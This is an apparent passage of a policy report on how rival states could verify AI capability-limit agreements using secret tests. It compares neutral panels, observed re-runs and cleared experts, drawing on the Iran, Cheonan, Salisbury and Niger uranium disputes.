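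The paper shows that researchers from rival countries can agree on which methods deserve study and sign the same text. This is useful because engineers from both sides would have to design the centre together. But the paper does not show that either government would send a model there. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September are much more limited.

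### What a valid signature cannot show

Suppose the re-run in the neutral data centre gives 121 passes out of 200, with valid signatures and all the fingerprints matching. A and B can then be confident that this model passed 121 of these items under these grading rules. But the signatures would also be valid if 40 of the passes came from answers that A's staff had left in the task folders. In that case, only 81 passes would be genuine, and B's model would be well under the limit at 40.5 per cent.

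An article in Lawfare explains that such techniques let one state be certain that another ran the code and data they agreed on. The code or data could still have faults. Programs can look for known faults, such as leftover answers, but someone has to think of each one first.

The hardest question is whether the test measures what the agreement prohibits. The limit in the original example concerns real industrial control systems, but A's simulated plant may have no alarms and no staff to notice a stopped pump. B would say that its model could never succeed at a real plant. A would reply that an attacker needs only one badly defended plant, and that such plants are common. Both could accept every number from the enclave and still disagree about whether B had broken the agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because verifying a score does not show that the technical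 rule addresses the danger that worried the states.

A and B could settle part of the question before any dispute by attaching twenty public example tasks to the agreement and requiring the secret items to resemble them in kind and difficulty. Older models could attempt both sets inside the enclave, which would show whether the secret items were much easier. People who know how such plants work and have permission to read the items would still have to judge whether they were realistic.

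## Which arrangements convinced accused states and third parties in past disputes

No government has yet contested an AI compliance verdict before an outside body, so evidence about what persuades governments has to come from older disputes. In four of them, the accused state could not examine all the evidence against it. These disputes concerned Iran's nuclear research, the sinking of a South Korean warship, a poisoning in the English city of Salisbury, and Iraq's supposed purchase of uranium from Niger. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and none involved a test that loses its value once the accused has seen it.

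### Iran and the "alleged studies"

In the mid-2000s, member states gave the IAEA documents describing secret Iranian work from before 2004, which inspectors called the "alleged studies". The work consisted of a process for making uranium salts, tests of high explosives, and changes to a missile to carry a new spherical payload. Together, these looked like parts of a nuclear weapons programme.

Iran said the documents were forgeries. ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, explained why the agency, which he then led, could not let Iran examine them properly. Much of the material had arrived only in electronic form, and the agency had no authority to give Iran copies. He thought the investigation would clearly benefit from the release of the documents that would not help anyone build a weapon. In another statement under the same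 title, ElBaradei called on the states that had supplied the documents to let him share them. He also expected Iran to explain which details were correct and which it believed were invented.

A dispute over one business letter suggests that even producing an original document may settle little. The IAEA's copy had handwritten notes that seemed to connect separate parts of the alleged work. In January 2008 Iran showed an IAEA team the original, which had no notes. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) treated this as evidence of forgery, while the agency argued that the existence of the original linked Iran to the documents. According to Common Dreams (2008), which was also critical of the agency, officials who defended the annotated version thought the company had circulated several copies among its staff, which would also explain why the original had no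 notes.

The investigation moved faster after July 2015, when Iran and the agency agreed on a timetable. Iran sent written explanations on 15 August, the agency replied with questions on 8 September, and experts met until mid-October. The agency also checked some of the documents without handing them over. These documents described three workshops that had made parts for the missile project. Iran showed inspectors videos of all three and let them visit the two that were still operating, and the agency found that the workshops matched the descriptions. This made it less likely that someone had invented the whole file, although a well-informed forger could also have described real workshops.

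Iran's own explanations did not always help its case. The agency asked why Iran had developed fast-acting detonators with features useful in a nuclear weapon. Iran answered that it had wanted to prevent accidents with explosives, and cited five past accidents. The agency found that these did not fit the period and were unrelated to the detonator programme. Iran then cited six more from the right period, but at least one did not seem to involve a detonator.

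In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on work relevant to developing a nuclear explosive. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some skills, and it had no credible indications of such work after 2009. World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* reported that the agency's governing board adopted a resolution on the findings. The board also had a political reason to end the investigation, because the nuclear deal that Iran and six powers had reached that summer depended on it.

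The IAEA's report on Iran's alleged weapons work did not require either side's supporters to change their minds. The Iranian news agency Tasnim began its *IAEA Releases Report on PMD in Iran’s Nuclear Program* with the absence of credible indications of suspicious work, and only then quoted the finding about earlier activities. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons programmes, complained in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* that the agency had mostly repeated its evidence from 2011. Iran did get a public right of reply, since the IAEA circulated a summary of Iran's own assessment in *Communication dated 7 January 2016 received from the Permanent Mission* (2016).

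In November 2026, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel had bombed in June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

An AI inspectorate could learn from the workshop visits that a neutral panel can test a secret document's claims if they leave traces elsewhere, even when A's intelligence service will not release the document. Laura Rockwood, a former senior IAEA lawyer, argued in an Iran Watch podcast that analysis of public information lets others check a government's claims without exposing its sources. For an AI verdict, the public information might be the model's scores on published tasks of the same kind as the secret ones.

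### The sinking of the Cheonan

On 26 March 2010 an explosion broke the South Korean warship Cheonan in two near the sea border with North Korea, killing 46 sailors. South Korea set up a Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group of 74 investigators. Its report, *Investigation Result on the Sinking of ROKS “Cheonan”* (2010), lists 50 South Koreans, three of them recommended by the National Assembly, and 24 foreigners from the United States, Australia, Britain and Sweden. On 20 May the group announced that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship, and that the evidence pointed overwhelmingly to a North Korean submarine having fired it.

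Anyone could inspect photographs of the main physical evidence. Trawlers had pulled a torpedo's propellers, motor and steering section from the seabed near the site of the explosion, and the parts matched drawings that North Korea had given to foreign buyers. The case that a submarine had fired the torpedo also drew on classified material, including information that several small submarines had left a North Korean base two or three days before the explosion.

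North Korea denied responsibility and announced on the same day that it would send its own inspection group to examine the evidence. Seoul replied that the matter belonged before the military commission that handles violations of the armistice that ended the Korean War. North Korea rejected the commission as "nothing more than a name" and demanded evidence that left "no shred of doubt". It had boycotted the commission since 1994, when a South Korean officer became the senior member on the southern side. *Letter dated 23 July 2010 from the Permanent Representative* (Rice, 2010) passed a record of this exchange to the Security Council.

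At a press conference in June, North Korea's UN ambassador, Sin Son Ho, said that South Korea had no reason to refuse the inspectors if it had nothing to hide. He also warned that the Security Council would be taking sides if it debated the findings before his country had verified them (United Nations, *Press Conference on Situation in Korean Peninsula*, 2010). North Korean officers repeated the demand in July, at their first meeting with the US-led UN Command since the sinking (Associated Press, 2010). North Korea lost nothing by asking, and Seoul's continued refusal gave it an argument it could use for months.

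The accused state therefore saw only what the public saw. Three officers from Sweden, Switzerland and Poland saw more as members of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, which helps monitor the armistice. From 21 to 27 May, they observed the UN Command's review of the investigation, attending every session except the intelligence briefing. The Swedish officer received a censored version of that briefing, and the other two heard a separate one with selected intelligence. Rice attached the three officers' report.

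The observers concluded, "based on the information made available", that someone had violated the armistice. They called the review professional and objective, but asked for the same access to classified information as the countries with troops in the UN Command. As with METR's reviews of Anthropic, the criticism made their approval more believable. Still, North Korea had grounds to question the observers' neutrality, because Poland had joined NATO in 1999 and Sweden had supplied experts to the investigation under review. Under the WTO's ruling in the beef hormone case, B could object to an expert who had helped produce the original verdict, and it would probably extend the objection to that expert's government.

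The UN Command's team also stated its standard of proof, a good practice for an AI panel to copy. It required "clear and convincing" evidence, which would leave an objective person with no serious doubt, and concluded that the case met the higher standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A panel reviewing a test score of 52 per cent against a limit of 50 might well find that a breach was more likely than not, but that the evidence met neither standard.

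Russia sent its own naval experts, and Seoul let them examine the wreckage. The Moscow Times' *Russian Team Studies South Korean Sinking* noted that a Russian endorsement could help persuade China and others to support sanctions. But a Russian navy source told journalists that the four experts had found no convincing evidence of North Korean involvement, according to The Hindu's *Russian probe undercuts Cheonan sinking theory*. The Hankyoreh, a South Korean newspaper, described a leaked document in which the team suspected a mine (*Hankyoreh special*, 2010). A South Korean official told The Korea Times (2010) that, to his knowledge, Moscow was still reviewing the results and had reached no clear conclusion.

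Donald Gregg, a former American ambassador to Seoul, claimed in an interview republished by TokyoProgressive that South Korea had impeded the Russian team. Because Moscow published no report, outsiders could not judge the team's reasoning or be sure what it had concluded. A second investigation is much less useful if the investigators have no duty to publish their findings.

Some independent researchers disputed the physical evidence in detail. *Rush to Judgment*, by the physicist Lee and the political scientist Suh, listed inconsistencies in the official account. The South China Morning Post's *Cheonan sceptics* quoted their call for a new investigation and pointed out that most of the foreign experts came from Seoul's allies. Daily NK's *South Korea Refutes North Korean Refutations of Investigation Results* recounts how South Korea's defence ministry answered North Korea's objections one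 by one. People could argue about the physical evidence because the torpedo parts and the wreck were on display, but nobody outside the investigation could argue about the submarine intelligence in the same way.

The Security Council took more than a month to agree on a statement. The text, published in the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Attack on Republic of Korea Naval Ship ‘Cheonan’* (2010), expresses deep concern "in view of" the investigators' findings and condemns "the attack". It calls for measures against "those responsible" without naming them, and "takes note" of North Korea's denial. South Korea could point out that the Council had called the sinking an attack. RFE/RL reported that Sin called the statement a "great diplomatic victory" for North Korea.

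### The nerve agent in Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists. Prime Minister Theresa May later said it was highly likely that Russia was responsible. She gave Russia until the end of the next day to explain. Russia denied involvement and asked for a sample. It also argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave it 10 days to answer a request for clarification.

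Britain then asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, to check its identification of the poison. The OPCW's team took blood from the Skripals and from a police officer who had fallen ill. The team collected its own samples at contaminated places and took portions of the samples British officials had gathered, so that laboratories could compare the two. Laboratories on the OPCW's approved list analysed the samples.

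On 12 April the OPCW published a short summary that confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and described it as very pure. It put the chemical's name and structure in a classified report, which it shared at Britain's request with all the convention's members, including Russia. This is a good model of partial disclosure, because Russia's government received the evidence without the OPCW publishing a nerve agent's formula. A could not fully copy the arrangement, because an AI test item is most sensitive when B reads it.

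The OPCW did not determine who had used the poison. Britain based that part of its case on police work and intelligence, some of which it shared with its allies. Russia could therefore accept the chemical findings without admitting any role in the poisoning.

Russia called a special session of the OPCW's Executive Council on 4 April, eight days before the laboratory results came out, and joined China and Iran in proposing a joint British-Russian investigation. The British delegation called the idea "perverse", since it would give the suspect a part in the inquiry. Six members voted for the proposal, 15 voted against, and 17 abstained. Britain could say that only six states had supported Russia, while Russia included the abstentions and said that 23 had declined to side with the West. Because the council voted before seeing the laboratory results, we cannot infer from the abstentions whether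 the laboratory work convinced anyone.

Russia did not accept that the results vindicated Britain either. Two days after the summary came out, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical, the incapacitating agent BZ, in the samples. The OPCW replied that its own staff had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to check the laboratories' work, and that the precursor had nothing to do with Salisbury. An AI panel that mixed decoy transcripts from other models with those of B's model could face the same problem. If a grader's notes leaked, B could present a comment about a decoy as a secret finding in its favour. The panel should therefore publish a commitment to the list of decoys beforehand, and open it if anyone makes such a claim.

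Russia has never accepted responsibility for the poisoning, but in 2019 it joined the convention's other members in adding Novichok agents to the official lists of controlled chemicals. The two sides could cooperate on controlling the chemicals while still disagreeing about who was responsible for the attack.

### The Niger uranium papers

The fourth dispute ended in the accused state's favour, at least formally. In January 2003, US President George W. Bush said in his State of the Union address that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Africa. The United States had letters and other documents describing a sale of 500 tonnes by Niger. Iraq denied any such deal.

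Washington gave the papers to the IAEA in early February, about four months after obtaining them. The inspectors compared the format, contents and signatures of the letters with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government. They found a letter dated 2000 bearing the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, and another that cited an outdated constitution. Iraq also gave the agency an account of its relations with Niger, including a 1999 visit by an Iraqi official that Iraq thought might have started the rumour. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that the papers were not authentic, and that outside experts agreed.

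An international agency reached this result without Iraq having to send an expert to Washington, because the agency had the actual documents and knew where to find real ones for comparison. In the Iranian case, the same agency had mainly electronic copies, and many of the records that could have confirmed or refuted them belonged to Iran. Neutral reviewers will therefore do better if they can compare the evidence with something neither side controls. For a secret AI test, this could be older models that both sides know well.

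The finding did not prevent the invasion of Iraq. Vice President Dick Cheney said on 16 March that ElBaradei was wrong about Iraq's nuclear programme, and the war began four days later. In July the White House admitted the uranium claim should not have been in the speech. Britain stood by its own version of the claim, saying it had other intelligence. ElBaradei had discredited a set of papers, but neither government had based its whole case for war on them.

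The American claims about Iraq also did lasting damage to the accusers. At the press conference about the Cheonan in 2010, Sin reminded journalists of those claims and warned the Security Council against believing another lie. If one of A's AI verdicts turns out to be false, the next state A accuses will certainly mention it.

### Separating the procedure from the alliances

In all these disputes, governments mostly believed friendly governments. That makes it hard to tell how much the procedures contributed, but the order of events helps a little. By the end of March 2018, more than 20 countries had expelled over 100 Russian diplomats because of the Salisbury poisoning. The OPCW had not yet reported, so its laboratory findings cannot have persuaded them. Austria, an EU member outside NATO, expelled nobody and did not change that decision when the results came out.

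The Security Council's statement on the Cheonan is also a poor measure of whom the evidence had convinced. China and Russia could each have blocked it, so its careful wording shows what they were willing to accept, and they might have insisted on that wording even after a flawless investigation. The neutral observers are better evidence, because Switzerland gained little by endorsing Seoul's version. But the Swiss officer had to rely on intelligence that others had selected.

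A procedure's effect is easiest to see when the people using it reach a conclusion that is awkward for them. The IAEA contradicted its most powerful member over the Niger uranium claim, and the White House later conceded the point. At the Banbury centre, Huawei's executives endorsed a report that criticised their company's engineering. A panel of A's allies that confirmed A's verdict would give third parties much weaker evidence.

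States that have not taken sides may be the most important ones to convince. The OPCW's council has 41 members and needs two thirds of them, or 28, to decide a matter of substance. Suppose an AI agreement has a council with the same rules, and state A wants it to approve sanctions against state B. If 15 members support A from the start, A needs 13 more from among those that are not B's friends. Some of these will vote according to trade or aid, but a government with no strong interest in the dispute can use a credible panel report to justify its vote at home.

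Third parties may also react differently to secrecy itself. A state that relies on intelligence from A's allies for its own safety may be used to accepting conclusions without seeing the evidence. A government that remembers the 2003 claims about Iraqi weapons may want to know who has checked the evidence and how much of it they saw. The Cheonan observers disclosed how much they saw in a footnote listing what they had attended and what they had missed. B could use the gaps listed in such a footnote to challenge the observers' conclusion, but without it nobody would have known how much weight to give that conclusion.

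### When a guilty state rejects every procedure

The record gives some support to the objection that these arrangements are pointless because a guilty state will reject any result that goes against it. Iran repeatedly stalled inspectors. At one workshop in 2003, according to Goldschmidt, it first refused access, then claimed to have no keys to one of the buildings, and let the agency take samples only in August, after considerable changes to the premises. North Korea and Russia still deny the acts that others attribute to them. No reviewer could have guaranteed that any of these governments would admit what it was accused of.

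But the procedure can still change what third parties believe. Suppose a third party thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is guilty. A offers B a review that a guilty state would accept 20 per cent of the time and an innocent one 80 per cent of the time. If B refuses, the probability of guilt rises to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90.

Now suppose A offers a review by its own allies, with no access to the tasks, so that even an innocent state would accept only 30 per cent of the time. If B refuses this one, the probability of guilt is

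(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.73.

The figures are invented, but they show that refusing damages B only if an innocent state would probably have agreed. A therefore has a selfish reason to offer fair terms, even if it is certain that B is guilty.

Innocent states may also have good reasons to refuse. In November 2026, Iran argued that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would learn the results of any inspection and could use them for further attacks, The Jerusalem Post reported. Iran could make this argument whether or not it had something to hide. B might similarly fear that a panel with access to its unreleased model would help A attack or copy the model. Third parties should treat a refusal as weaker evidence of a violation if the procedure leaves such a risk, and A can make a refusal stronger evidence by removing the risk.

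An accused state may also ask for a procedure that it expects the other side to reject. Seoul suspected North Korea of this, and London suspected Russia. During a crisis, each side proposes whatever suits it, so it is hard to tell a sincere request from a tactical one. If the two states agreed on the procedure years earlier, B has to use it or explain why it will not. B can show it is serious by taking a risk, such as depositing a sealed copy of its model with a neutral body before it knows who will sit on the panel.

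Goldschmidt wanted to settle the consequences of obstruction in advance too. He noticed that states breaking nuclear rules often hope for protection from one of the five countries with a Security Council veto, so he proposed that the Council adopt a general resolution before a case arose. If the IAEA found a state in breach and asked for wider access, the Council would automatically grant that access. If the state still did not cooperate, it would have to suspend its sensitive nuclear work, and after that other countries would have to stop military cooperation with it. The Council has never adopted such a resolution, and those five countries would have to give up some of their freedom to do so. An AI agreement could start with the smaller step of treating obstruction by either side as conceding the point.

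The procedure helps an innocent state most. Iraq needed someone independent, with access to the Niger papers, to expose them as forgeries, because its own denials could not. In the example with 124 passes out of 200 and a limit of 50 per cent, B may be sure that its model cannot break into control systems, but its own tests will convince few people. If a panel reports that 40 of the passes came from a leaked answer file, B's friends and most undecided states will drop the accusation, and A will struggle to maintain sanctions. This would not prove that B's model is harmless, because a faulty test leaves the model's real ability unknown. A could fix the test and run it again.

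### Comparing the three options

North Korea asked to send its own inspectors, and Russia asked to take part in the investigation. Both requests resemble the cleared-expert option more than the others, which suggests that accused states value having their own people involved. Both accusers refused, and neither had a way to limit what the visitors could do. The IAEA's work on the Niger papers is the nearest precedent for a neutral panel with full access. The OPCW's analysis in the Salisbury case partly resembles both a panel and a re-run, because independent laboratories repeated Britain's measurement.

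The ratings below are judgements based on these precedents and the constructed examples. They assume a fairly good version of each option: B nominates the experts, a lottery picks the panel from a list after both sides have struck names from it, and the re-run uses neutral machines. If anyone can already download B's model, all three options protect B equally well, since B has no secret weights to lose.

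| Test | Cleared expert | Neutral panel | Observed re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds errors | Judgement: good. The expert knows how B's model behaves and is motivated to look hard, but reads only a sample of the items. | Judgement: very good. The panel can read every pass and run the model, though it may miss quirks that B's engineers would notice. | Judgement: fair. It catches bad luck, a wrong model or a misreported score, but repeats any fault that runs through all the items. |
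| Protects the test | Judgement: poor. B can question the expert at home, and A cannot punish a leak there. | Judgement: fair. Members have less reason to help B, but they see everything and spies will target them. | Judgement: good. Observers never read an item. On B's own machines the rating would be poor, because B could record every question. |
| Protects the model | Judgement: very good. The expert examines A's files, and B need not hand over its weights. | Judgement: fair. The panel needs to use the model, so B has to trust it with an unreleased system. | Judgement: fair. Protected hardware could hide the weights from A, but it remains unproven against rival states, and the scores may reveal weaknesses. |
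| Acceptable to the accused | Judgement: good. B gets an answer from someone it chose, as North Korea wanted in 2010, though A's vetting may make B suspicious. | Judgement: fair. B will accept strangers more readily if A did not pick them, but it has to rely on their word. | Judgement: fair. B can watch and count, but cannot see whether the questions are reasonable, which was close to Iran's complaint about documents it could not keep. |
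| Persuasive to third parties | Judgement: poor when the expert supports B, because others will expect that. Good when the expert confirms A's verdict in public. | Judgement: good. Independent reviewers exposed the Niger papers, and even Washington eventually conceded. A panel of A's allies would rate much lower. | Judgement: fair. Anyone can check that the score came out the same, but few outsiders can tell whether the test measures the right thing. |
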